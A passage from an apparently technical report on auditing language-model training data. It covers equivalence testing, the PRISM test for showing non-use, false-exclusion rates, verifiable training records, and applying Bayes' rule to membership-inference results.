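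The inference is cautiously worded, and it draws on two methods and a comparison between model families. But LLM Dataset Inference missed about half of the known uses elsewhere in the audit, and nobody has measured how often it would miss training on GSM8K in a Gemma model. Testing three sizes of Gemma 3 provides weaker evidence than three independent tests would, because the sizes share much of their training procedure and the auditors used the same questions each time. Whatever causes a miss at one size may cause a miss at all of them. The Common Crawl text, for example, went undetected at every Pythia size.

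The CoDeC scores are weak evidence too. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the GSM8K training split, but its CoDeC scores there were 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.56 for the 7-billion one and 0.17 for the 13-billion one. CoDeC's own cut-off would wrongly classify the two larger models as not having trained on the problems. Size alone doesn't explain Gemma 3's low scores, since Qwen 3 models of similar size scored higher, but Gemma models may tend to score low even on data they trained on. MedGemma, Google's medical variant of Gemma, had the lowest MedQA scores of the seven medical models, all of which had trained on MedQA.

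Google may well have left GSM8K out, but these results provide almost no evidence either way. It would be more informative to continue training a copy of Gemma 3 on the GSM8K split, mixed with a large amount of other text, and then run the same tests. If the tests reliably flagged the copy, their failure to flag the original would be much stronger evidence that Google left GSM8K out.

### Testing against the smallest effect of training

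A better procedure is for the auditor to assume that training left a difference of at least a certain size, then check whether the data contradict this assumption. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, or non-inferiority testing when only one direction of the difference matters.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual equivalence test, which combines two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a range of effects they consider negligible. They then test whether the true effect is below the top of the range and whether it is above the bottom. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the true effect lies inside the range. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the range.

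Training should only raise membership scores, so the auditor needs only the test against the upper end. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of weak electrical brain stimulation, likewise used a single one-sided test because only one direction was of interest. The auditor sets a margin $M$, the smallest average difference that training would leave, and calculates the upper confidence limit

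$$U=\bar d+t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t_{0.95,\,n-1}$ is the value that the t-distribution exceeds 5% of the time. If $U$ is below $M$, the data exclude an effect as large as the margin.

Suppose the auditor knows that training would leave a difference of 0.0221 nats per token, the average that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single exposure. The observed mean difference is 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. With 20 pairs, the standard error is 0.0069 and the upper limit is 0.002 + 1.729 × 0.0069, or 0.0139, which is below the 0.0221 margin. With five pairs, the standard error is 0.0138 and the upper limit is 0.002 + 2.132 × 0.0138, or 0.0315, so the data are compatible with the full effect of training.

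The ordinary p-values in these two cases are 0.39 and 0.45, which gives no hint that one sample excludes the margin and the other doesn't. The table adds two more cases with the same standard deviation:

| Pairs | Mean difference | Ordinary one-sided p-value | Upper limit | Excludes 0.0221? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.0315 | No |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.0139 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0339 | No |
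| 400 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | Yes |

In the last row, the difference is significantly above zero and significantly below the margin. Tomek and colleagues describe such an effect as real but possibly too small to matter. In an audit it may still matter a lot, because training on a fifth of the documents would produce a difference of about this size. A slight mismatch between the suspect documents and their partners would also produce one.

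If the true difference is zero, excluding an effect takes as many pairs as detecting it would. An 80% chance of success requires 13 pairs when $d_z$ is 0.71 and 87 when it is 0.27. The 20-pair audit with a $d_z$ of 0.27 could not have excluded training even if the observed mean had been zero, because the upper confidence limit would still have been 0.39 standard deviations, which is above 0.27. Excluding training with an observed mean of zero would have required about 40 pairs.

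The auditor must fix the margin before seeing the results, as *Equivalence Tests* recommends. Otherwise, an auditor with five pairs and an upper limit of 0.0315 could choose a margin of 0.04 and claim that the data rule out training.

### Nobody knows the margin for an undisclosed model

In most fields, researchers set the margin by judging which effects matter. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. Earlier work suggests that a change of about 0.3 pH units could cause this, so researchers who want to rule out acidity as the explanation might set a stricter margin of 0.1. But in an audit, the margin depends on how the developer trained the model, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

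The right margin depends on the model's size, how often and when it saw the documents, and any later training, so 0.0221 may be far off. The next table shows how many pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of excluding each effect if the true difference were zero and the spread stayed the same. The 35% comes from Banaei and colleagues' comparison of two text formats, and the 20% is only an illustration.

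| How the developer used the documents | Mean difference (nats per token) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, once, late in training | 0.0221 | 13 |
| Half of them | 0.0111 | 50 |
| All, in a different text format (35% of the effect) | 0.0077 | 100 |
| All, early enough that 20% of the effect remains | 0.0044 | 310 |
| Half, in a different format, with 20% remaining | 0.0008 | 10,000 |

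A very small margin would cover every row in the table, but it would not be safe even with a large sample. The spillover onto unused StackExchange posts, for example, was 0.0066 nats per token, about eight times the last margin in the table. With a margin that small, a slight mismatch in subject matter could outweigh the effect the auditor is trying to exclude.

Other statistical methods need the same missing information. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, lists likelihood ratios and Bayes factors as ways to find evidence for no effect. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. With 20 pairs, a mean of 0.002 and a known standard deviation of 0.0309, the data are about 66 times as probable if the true difference is zero as they are if it is 0.0221, which is strong evidence against the kind of training that would produce that difference. When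 the alternative is a true difference of 0.0044, the ratio is 1.02, so the data are almost no evidence against the kind of training that would produce the smaller difference.

Documents that the developer is known to have trained on could in principle supply the margin. Shetty and colleagues point out that LLM Dataset Inference could test for non-use if the auditor had such documents from the same distribution as the suspect set. The auditor would check whether the suspect documents scored clearly lower than the known ones. Auditors rarely have such documents for an undisclosed model, and even these could mislead if the developer had repeated them more often or used them later in training. PRISM, Shetty and colleagues' own test for non-use, instead uses a second model trained on the suspect set as the comparison.

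Even when the margin is known, the test bounds only the average effect, which is weaker than a bound on use. In the 20-pair example, the upper limit of 0.0139 is 63% of the effect of training on every document. The auditor can rule out that the developer used the whole collection once under the conditions behind the margin, but not that the developer used half of it. To have an 80% chance of ruling out the use of even a tenth of the documents, the auditor would need about 1,200 pairs.

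### When bias hides the effect

The upper limit accounts for chance variation but not for bias. If the suspect documents are harder to predict than their matches for some other reason, the observed mean is the effect of training minus that difference in difficulty. An observed mean of 0.002 could be a full training effect of 0.0221 with a bias of −0.0201. More pairs would narrow the interval around 0.002 and make the false exclusion of a full effect look more certain. Biases in this direction occur. Llama 2 was more confident about PaCoST's paraphrases than about the originals, and unused arXiv papers gained more than StackExchange posts that the model had trained on.

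Scoring errors that shrink the measured training effect can also make the test wrongly exclude training. Suppose the developer trained on LaTeX text and the auditor scores PDF text, which reduces the effect to 35% of its size. With 50 pairs and a margin of 0.0221, the test would wrongly exclude training about 94% of the time. Random noise makes a false exclusion less likely because it widens the confidence interval.

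Auditors can catch some of these errors by running the same procedure on documents that the model certainly trained on. This was possible in the 2026 audit for the Pile's Common Crawl text. The p-values were between 0.95 and 1.00 for the part that the Pythia models had trained on and 1.00 for the part that they had not, so a p-value of 1.00 was not clear evidence of non-use.

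## Tests designed to show that a dataset was not used

In the tests described so far, a significant result is evidence that the developer trained on the dataset. Shetty and colleagues designed PRISM, published in March 2026, so that a significant result would be evidence that the developer did *not* train on it. Developers facing copyright claims want this kind of evidence, as do companies that share documents under agreements that forbid training on them.

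The mistake to worry about is then a false exclusion. The false-exclusion rate is the proportion of the datasets a developer used that the test rules out. Anyone relying on PRISM needs to know this rate, and the p-value doesn't provide it.

### PRISM step by step

PRISM ranks the suspect documents by their difficulty for each of three models and compares the rankings. The first model is the target, the model under audit. The second is a reference model that cannot have trained on the documents, usually because it predates them. The auditor makes the third, called the distilled reference, by training a copy of the reference on the suspect documents.

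This training combines two goals. The copy learns to predict the documents' actual tokens, as in ordinary training, and it also learns to imitate the target's probabilities for every possible next token, which is called distillation. The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_D)$$

where CE is the copy's ordinary loss on the documents and KL measures how far its predictions $P_D$ are from the target's predictions $P_T$. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of predictions before the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Shetty and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 0.7 and a $\tau$ of 2. The distilled reference is supposed to approximate the target as it would be if it had trained on the documents. With 500 documents, making it takes only about 31 updates.

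The auditor then computes every document's Min-K%++ score under all three models and ranks the documents by score for each model. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a document's two ranks. The test statistic is

$$\hat\Delta=\rho_{RT}-\rho_{DT}$$

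the target's correlation with the reference minus its correlation with the distilled reference.

Two models that have not trained on the documents should rank them similarly by difficulty. Training changes the ranking, because a model tends to improve most on the documents that were hardest at first. The target's ranking should therefore be closer to the reference's if the target has not trained on the documents, and closer to the distilled reference's if it has.

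The next table gives invented rankings of six documents, where 1 is the hardest. For simplicity, both targets share one distilled reference, although a real audit would make a separate one for each target.

| Document | Reference | Distilled reference | Target not trained on the documents | Target recently trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
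| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

For the untrained target, the squared differences from the reference's ranks add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The squared differences from the distilled reference's ranks add up to 22, so that correlation is 0.37, and $\hat\Delta$ is 0.51. For the trained target, the correlation is 0.49 with the reference and 0.89 with the distilled reference, so $\hat\Delta$ is −0.40.

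To get a p-value, the auditor bootstraps the documents 10,000 times and recomputes $\hat\Delta$ for each resample. The auditor then counts the resamples in which $\hat\Delta$ is zero or less, adds one, and divides the sum by 10,001. If the count is 1,129, the p-value is 0.113. Shetty and colleagues read a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of non-use and treat anything higher as inconclusive.

### Results on used and unused datasets

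Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets, including Enron emails, court opinions from the Freelaw collection, and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. Four original Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, had not trained on any of them. All 32 p-values for these models were 0.0001 or 0.0002, and 0.0001 is the lowest value possible with 10,000 resamples.

The model that had used the data was the further-trained Pythia model from their PaCoST rerun. It had trained on one part of each dataset, mixed with 6 billion tokens of other text, and the researchers had held back the other part. For the parts that the model had used and the parts held back, the results were:

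| Source | $\hat\Delta$, used part | p-value, used part | p-value, unused part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | −0.262 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| Hacker News | 0.020 | 0.354 | 0.01 |
| ArXiv | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.0001 |
| Common Crawl | 0.024 | 0.302 | 0.02 |
| Reddit | −0.039 | 0.817 | 0.03 |
| Ubuntu | 0.053 | 0.162 | 0.0001 |
| Freelaw | −0.079 | 0.982 | 0.0001 |
| Enron | 0.077 | 0.128 | 0.0001 |

The best evidence for PRISM is that the test made no false exclusions and correctly excluded seven of the eight unused parts. Both columns of p-values come from the same model and the same sources, so the 6 billion tokens of other text cannot by themselves explain why the test excluded one part of a source and not the other. PRISM also needs no held-out documents in a real audit, and rankings are less sensitive than raw scores to differences in model size. In another experiment, the p-values stayed stable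 until the sample fell below about 150 documents.

Some of the contrasts are weak, however. The Hacker News p-values of 0.354 and 0.01 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but if their standard errors are similar, the two parts differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The two Common Crawl parts differ by about 1.1.

### What a significant result rejects

The null hypothesis in PRISM is that the true $\Delta$ is zero or less. A p-value of 0.0001 is strong evidence that the target ranks documents of this kind more like the reference than like the distilled reference. This result supports the separate claim that the developer did not use the documents only because, empirically, training on documents usually changes their ranking enough to make $\Delta$ negative.

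That regularity can fail if the trace of training is faint. Suppose a third target trained on the six documents long ago and now ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Its correlation is 0.83 with the reference and 0.60 with the distilled reference, so $\hat\Delta$ is 0.23. With enough documents showing this pattern, the test would exclude a dataset that the developer had used. A faint trace can therefore lead to a highly significant result in PRISM, whereas it leads to a non-significant one in an ordinary membership test.

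The regularity was already failing in the experiment. $\hat\Delta$ was above zero for five of the eight used datasets, and the test avoided false exclusions there only because the samples were too small for the differences to be significant. For arXiv, the published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.045. If the true $\Delta$ were 0.054, the observed value, the chance of a false exclusion would rise with the number of documents:

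| Documents | Chance of a false exclusion |
|---|---|
| 500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 98% |

The calculation is approximate, because a larger dataset would also change the training of the distilled reference. But it shows that the significance level of 0.05 doesn't limit the false-exclusion rate, since it limits errors only when $\Delta$ is zero or less.

Most real audits would involve fainter traces than this experiment did. The model saw at most 6 billion more tokens after each suspect document, and each update used only 40 sequences, so every document had a large share in the update that included it. In OLMo 2's mid-training, each update used 512 much longer chunks, and Banaei and colleagues found that 39% of a document's peak effect remained after about 8 to 13 billion more tokens. Large models train on trillions of tokens. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that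 their experiment only approximates full pretraining and that longer training could change the results.

Further training to turn a model into a chatbot could also disturb the rankings. In the OLMo 2 experiment, this training preserved most of the average effect but changed which documents showed it. The correlation between the pairs' effects before and after the full procedure was only 0.32. PRISM's published results don't include a chat model, so it is unclear whether chatbot training would make false exclusions more common.

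The paper states two other limits. PRISM assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it. If the developer used a fifth of the documents, the other four-fifths would keep roughly their original ranking, and the test could easily exclude the whole dataset. The auditor must also know when the documents first appeared, to choose a reference model that was not trained on them. If the reference and the target were both trained on the documents, their rankings might agree for that reason, and the test could wrongly exclude the dataset.

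Shetty and colleagues also tried a simpler paired test. They reasoned that a model that had not trained on the documents should score them lower than one that had, so they compared each document's Min-K%++ score under the target with its score under the distilled reference, and used a paired t-test to check whether the target's scores were lower. The test wrongly indicated non-use for all eight datasets that the target had used, with p-values between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. For models that had not used the data, it was significant in only 24 of 32 cases, so it was more likely to indicate non-use when the model had used the data. The distilled reference had just finished training on the documents and nothing else, so it could easily score them higher than a model that had seen them once among billions of tokens.

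### The choice of reference model

For the main results on the 410-million-parameter models, the reference was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Shetty and colleagues repeated the test on four of the used datasets with smaller references. The p-values were:

| Reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | ArXiv | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
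| 160 million parameters | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With the two smaller references, six of the eight p-values are below 0.05, and all six are false exclusions. One would remain at a threshold of 0.001. With the smallest reference, the evidence that Common Crawl was not used is slightly stronger for the model that had used it (p = 0.030) than for the one that had not (p = 0.043).

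Shetty and colleagues conclude that the reference model must be large enough, but they don't say how large, and its size relative to the target may matter more than its absolute size. The smaller references had about a sixth and two-fifths as many parameters as the target. In the main results for the larger Pythia models, the reference for the Pile datasets had 410 million parameters, and the largest target had 17 times as many. The test correctly excluded every dataset in those cases, but so would a test that always returned "not used". The paper has no larger model that trained on the data, so its results cannot show how often PRISM would wrongly exclude a used dataset when the target is that much larger than the reference.

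Real audits are likely to have a similar mismatch. The target will often be a recent, large model, while the reference must be older than the suspect documents. For MMLU, GPT-2 XL is old enough, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters and its tokeniser differs from those of most newer models. Shetty and colleagues tested only models with the same or similar tokenisers and did not try to align different tokenisers.

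### Eight datasets and one model

Even with the larger reference, eight tests without a false exclusion are too few to show that the false-exclusion rate is low. If the true rate were $r$ and the tests were independent, the chance of no false exclusions would be $(1-r)^8$. This is 5% when $r$ is about 31%, so the results are consistent with any rate up to that value at the usual 95% confidence level.

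The eight tests are also not independent, because they all use the same target model. If something about that training run made traces unusually easy to detect, all eight tests would have benefited. The bootstrap cannot reveal this, because it resamples documents but keeps the three models fixed. Even when an audit concerns only one target, deciding whether its $\hat\Delta$ indicates non-use requires knowing what values are typical of models that *did* train on the data, and those values vary between training runs.

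In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in other research on language models, where a result from one trained model may not hold for the training procedure in general. They trained 25 versions of BERT with different random starting weights and data orders. Their Multi-Bootstrap method resamples both the models and the test items, so its confidence intervals reflect variation in both. A study of PRISM could do the same with several targets trained on the suspect documents. An auditor running a single audit cannot retrain the target but could at least make several distilled references with different random seeds, since each takes few updates.

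The same target also influenced the design of the test. Shetty and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ by comparing the original and continued-training models on a ninth dataset, from Wikipedia. They wanted $\hat\Delta$ to be positive for the original model and negative for the model that had used the data. At a $\lambda$ of 0.6, $\hat\Delta$ was −0.1 for the second model, which they considered too close to zero, so they chose 0.7, where it was −0.25. That safety margin did not hold on the other eight used datasets, where $\hat\Delta$ averaged −0.02. A higher $\lambda$ would make false exclusions less likely but would also make the test miss more datasets that the developer did leave out.

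### Measuring the false-exclusion rate

In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in European data protection, where an organisation may want to show that nobody can recover personal data from a model it plans to release. They argue that regulators should treat tests of this like other measurement methods. Researchers would validate a test on cases with a known answer and state its detection limit, bias and uncertainty before an organisation applied it to a real case.

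For PRISM, the detection limit would be the weakest trace of training at which the false-exclusion rate stays acceptably low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test 59 independent models trained on the data and find no false exclusions. If they found one, they would need 93 models. The models should differ in how many copies of the data they were trained on, how much other training followed, and what share of the dataset was used. The reference model should be smaller than the target by the same margin as in a real audit, and researchers should fix the settings beforehand.

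Doing 59 full-scale training runs for this purpose would be too expensive, but continued training of small models is much cheaper. Shetty and colleagues trained all their models on an L40S, a data-centre graphics processor, so repeating their experiment with different seeds and amounts of other text seems feasible.

The existing Hubble models by Wei and colleagues could provide a harder test. They include four models trained on inserted text and four counterparts trained without it. Six more trained on the inserted text only during particular phases, and Wei and colleagues used them to show that models can forget text that no longer appears in training. These six would show whether PRISM wrongly reports that a dataset was not used when the model has forgotten it. Even zero errors across ten independent models would only show that the false-exclusion rate is below about 26%.

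PRISM could also be checked on the documents from the coin-flip experiment by Banaei and colleagues. The 4,832 inserted documents would make 32 separate collections of 150, and their partners would make 32 matching unused collections. Running PRISM on all 64 would measure how often it wrongly excludes used collections and correctly excludes unused ones on closely comparable text, although only for one model.

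### Dates and corpus searches

Dates can show that a dataset was not used, without using the model's scores. A developer cannot have trained a model on documents written after it published the model's weights. This evidence is stronger than any p-value in this field, and PRISM relies on it to choose its reference.

A training cut-off stated by the developer is weaker evidence, because the auditor has to trust it and because later stages of training may use newer text than the main stage. A dataset can also contain older text. A benchmark released in 2026 may contain exam questions that have been online for ten years, so a cut-off before its release rules out training on the benchmark file but not on the questions.

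If the developer has published the training data, the auditor can search it. A search that finds nothing is useful only if it covers all the data and would detect a copy. The public index that Nik Khah used for copy counts leaves out the last stage of OLMo 2's pretraining. It also matches text exactly, so it misses a copy with a different quotation mark or line break. Searching for a 140-word paragraph from a novel typically returns a count of zero even when the training data contains the novel. A broken query also returns nothing, so Nik Khah began each batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the data.

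Searching for partial overlap catches more copies. For the 13-token search in *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data separately for each model size, because some later stages used different data. Such a search can still miss short or heavily paraphrased overlaps, as Banaei and colleagues note about their 40-word search.

An empty search also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing of the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can complete a passage word for word even if the training data contains none of the passage's sequences of a chosen length. The experiments used both exact and approximate filters to remove such passages from the data. An empty search is therefore better evidence that the file is not in the corpus than that the model has had no exposure to its content.

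### Verifiable training records

A search of published data also relies on the developer having published everything it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier retrains the model over a few stretches between checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's. The verifier also checks that each checkpoint predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well, as it would in a real training run. The starting weights and the order of the data depend on a cryptographic hash of the dataset, which makes a false record harder to construct. Apart from the retraining, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

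To check a claim of non-use, the verifier has to detect data that the developer used but left out of the record. Retraining a stretch can reveal such data, but the verifier can retrain only a few. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens, whereas a benchmark of 500 questions with 100 tokens each has only 50,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and so "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

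The checkpoints could still help an auditor who suspects a particular dataset. The memorisation check fails for undisclosed data because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test, but this auditor does, and could score them under every checkpoint to look for a sudden improvement. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero until a document was inserted, then jumped before the model began to forget the document. Those measurements used a nearly identical control run, which most auditors would not have. The method also works only if the checkpoints are genuine.

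In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, their software adds an entry to a signed chain, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after. It then repeats a random sample of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1% of the updates almost always detected data additions large enough to be useful for tampering with a model. In the main test on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer.

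A small benchmark may still go undetected. If the auditor can detect the addition only by repeating an update that contained it, 500 questions spread over 500 updates would be caught more than 99% of the time, but the same questions in a single update would be caught 1% of the time. The data hashes identify only exact text, so a reworded copy would not match the auditor's version even if the developer had declared it. The record covers only the run it describes, so if the developer started from an existing model, that model's training data needs its own evidence.

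The checks available to an outsider depend on what the developer discloses. According to Liu and Sharma, it is possible to check that evaluation data was absent from training even when only the weights are public, but protection against a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a sample requires open training data. These two descriptions overlap, so anyone relying on a certificate that data was not used should find out which claim it supports.

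Cryptographers are working on proofs that would not require disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training update used data and weights the developer had committed to beforehand. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start, since it can leave most of the model unchanged, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs tied to the data's provenance. For full training, generating the proofs is still impractically slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per update for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, the 23,852 updates in OLMo 2's mid-training would take about 248 days.

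Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove a model's loss on some text instead. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof would let an auditor trust the scores from a model whose weights remain secret, but it does not establish what data the developer used. The auditor would still have to infer from the scores whether the developer had used the dataset.

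## From a p-value to a claim about training data

An auditor with a significant result wants to know how likely it is that the developer used the dataset. The p-value alone cannot provide this probability, because its calculation assumes that there is no difference to find. The auditor also needs the test's power, its real false-positive rate, and a prior, which is the probability the auditor gave to the developer having used the dataset before running the test.

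### Bayes' rule in an audit

Suppose auditors test 1,000 datasets and developers used 100 of them, so the prior is 10%. With 80% power, the test flags 80 of the 100 used datasets. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 unused ones. Of the 125 significant results, 80 are correct, so a significant result raises the probability of use from 10% to 64%. The 875 non-significant results include 20 used datasets, so a non-significant result lowers the probability to about 2%. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through the same figures for drug trials.

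If $\pi$ is the prior, $w$ the power and $f$ the real false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{used}\mid\text{significant})=\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)f}$$

For a non-significant result, $1-w$ replaces $w$ and $1-f$ replaces $f$. The table shows the probability of use after each kind of result:

| Prior | Power | Real false-positive rate | After a significant result | After a non-significant result |
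|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | one third | 21% | 3% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% | 42% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% | one third | 71% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% | 87% | 41% |

A false-positive rate of one third is realistic. The small bias that PaCoST showed on new image questions would produce about that rate in a test on 400 questions. On OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues found that LLM Dataset Inference flagged 6 of the 15 unused combinations of model and benchmark split (40%). A power of 33% is also realistic, since an auditor gets roughly that from 20 pairs with an earlier published model as the reference.

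A significant result multiplies the odds of use by $w/f$. This factor is 16 for the test in the first row and 2.4 for the biased test. With a false-positive rate of one third, the factor cannot exceed 3, however powerful the test is.

The 2% in the first row is low partly because the prior probability that the developer had used the dataset was only 10%. With a prior of 50%, the same non-significant result leaves a 17% probability of use, or 41% if the power is only 33%.

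The 64% is an average over all significant results, and a p-value just below 0.05 is much weaker evidence than the average. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) calculates that a p-value of 0.05 from a well-powered test is only about three times as probable if there is a real effect as if there is none. With a prior of 10%, 76% of such results would be false positives. A p-value of 0.001 is almost 100 times as probable under a real effect, so with the same prior 8% would be false positives. These figures assume a perfectly fair comparison.

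Nobody knows the right prior. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science, but admit that they don't know the true figure either. In an audit, the prior depends on the dataset. It should probably be far above 10% for a famous benchmark that has been online for years, and may be lower for an archive behind a paywall. Colquhoun suggests reporting the prior a reader would need for the risk that the result is a false positive to be 5%. For a p-value of 0.05, that prior is 87%, so the result would convince only readers who already thought contamination was likely.

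Researchers have often ignored the prior by testing equal numbers of members and non-members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, evaluated tests with lower priors, but *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) still finds this base-rate error in the literature. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured the combined effect of a low prior and an inaccurate false-positive rate. They ran a strong attack on image classifiers and set its threshold using other models, as an outsider would have to. The intended false-positive rate was 0.001%, but for one group of well-trained classifiers the actual rate averaged 0.017%. On average, 91% of the accusations were correct when half the candidates were members,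 71% when a tenth were, and 49% when a hundredth were.

### Claims that need different evidence

Even a high probability of use does not show exactly what the developer used. If the comparison is fair, a significant average difference supports the claim that the training data contained *some* of the documents or close copies of them, but any stronger claim needs more evidence.

**How much of the dataset was used.** The share can matter in court. Łapacz and colleagues point out that American fair-use law considers the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". If the auditor has documents that the developer certainly used and others that it certainly did not, a simple estimate is

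$$\text{share used}=\frac{\bar x_{\text{suspect}}-\bar x_{\text{unused}}}{\bar x_{\text{used}}-\bar x_{\text{unused}}}$$

where each $\bar x$ is a mean membership score. If the known used documents score 0.022 nats per token above the unused ones and the suspect documents score 0.011 above them, the estimate is 50%. But the suspect documents would also score 0.011 above the unused ones if the developer had used all of them and the model had forgotten half of the effect. The estimate is reliable only if the developer treated the known documents in the same way as the suspect ones.

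*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of suspect documents used in training without needing any documents known to have been used. It gives each suspect document a p-value by ranking its score among those of known unused documents. Unused documents have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used ones tend to have low p-values. If none of 1,000 suspect documents had been used, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9. If only 60 do, about 40% of the documents were probably used. The paper's estimator refines this idea.

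In tests on a 20-billion-parameter model, the average estimate based on Min-K% was within 6 percentage points of the true share at every share tested. Individual estimates were less accurate, with a typical error of about 14 points when the true share was 10%. With the zlib ratio, the average estimate was off by 21 points when the true share was 90%. A weak score makes the estimate too low because many documents used in training then also have high p-values. If the suspect documents are easier to predict than the unused ones, that difference can't be distinguished from partial use and distorts the estimate.

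Łapacz and colleagues' 2026 method needs neither kind of known document because it generates its own unused examples. With 1,000 images, its best average error was about 6 percentage points for one image generator and 22 for another. The experiments did not include language models or datasets with no used images. The method therefore estimates how much of a dataset a developer used, once other evidence has shown that the developer used some of it.

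To claim that a developer used *all* of a dataset, an auditor would need a search of the training data or a verified training record. Even if the estimated share is near 100%, the developer could have left out a few documents.

Evidence that a collection was used in training does not show that each document in it was used. Even with an almost ideal reference model, Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of individual documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Identifying which documents were used requires testing each one separately and limiting how many of the identifications are wrong.

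**Whether the source was the dataset or related text.** Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests on image classifiers often flag images that were not used in training but resemble images that were. On such images, the false-positive rate could be thousands of times higher than on the dataset as a whole. They imagine a trial in which an auditor lists images that a developer supposedly trained on. The developer responds with similar images that it could not have trained on, and shows that the test flags those too.

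Language models have the same problem. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced CoDeC, reports that some datasets that models had never seen reached scores of 60% because the training data contained related text. Auditors can anticipate the developer's response by writing new questions on the same topics after the model's release and testing those too. If the test also flags the new questions, the result supports only a claim about related material. To show that the model saw the exact wording, the auditor needs either a match in the training data or a published version that was chosen at random, in which case the rank bound limits false positives.

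The claim that **the benchmark score is inflated** is about accuracy, and it can be true even if the developer never used the benchmark's own questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, and found many semantic duplicates (items with the same content in different words), even though the developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat.

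The paper recommends reporting such a control, from the same field as the suspect benchmark and easy enough that the model scores well above chance. A gain on the suspect benchmark but not on the control suggests inflation. But the control does not always separate inflation from real learning. Training on duplicates of MBPP, a programming benchmark, also improved results on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. A question can also be in the training data without inflating the score, since later training can remove the benefit of having seen it.

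### Many models and many benchmarks

Suppose an auditor tests 25 models on four benchmarks that none of the models trained on. Even if the test is perfectly calibrated, these 100 tests will produce about five false accusations at a threshold of 0.05 and ten at 0.1. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation at 0.05 is over 99%.

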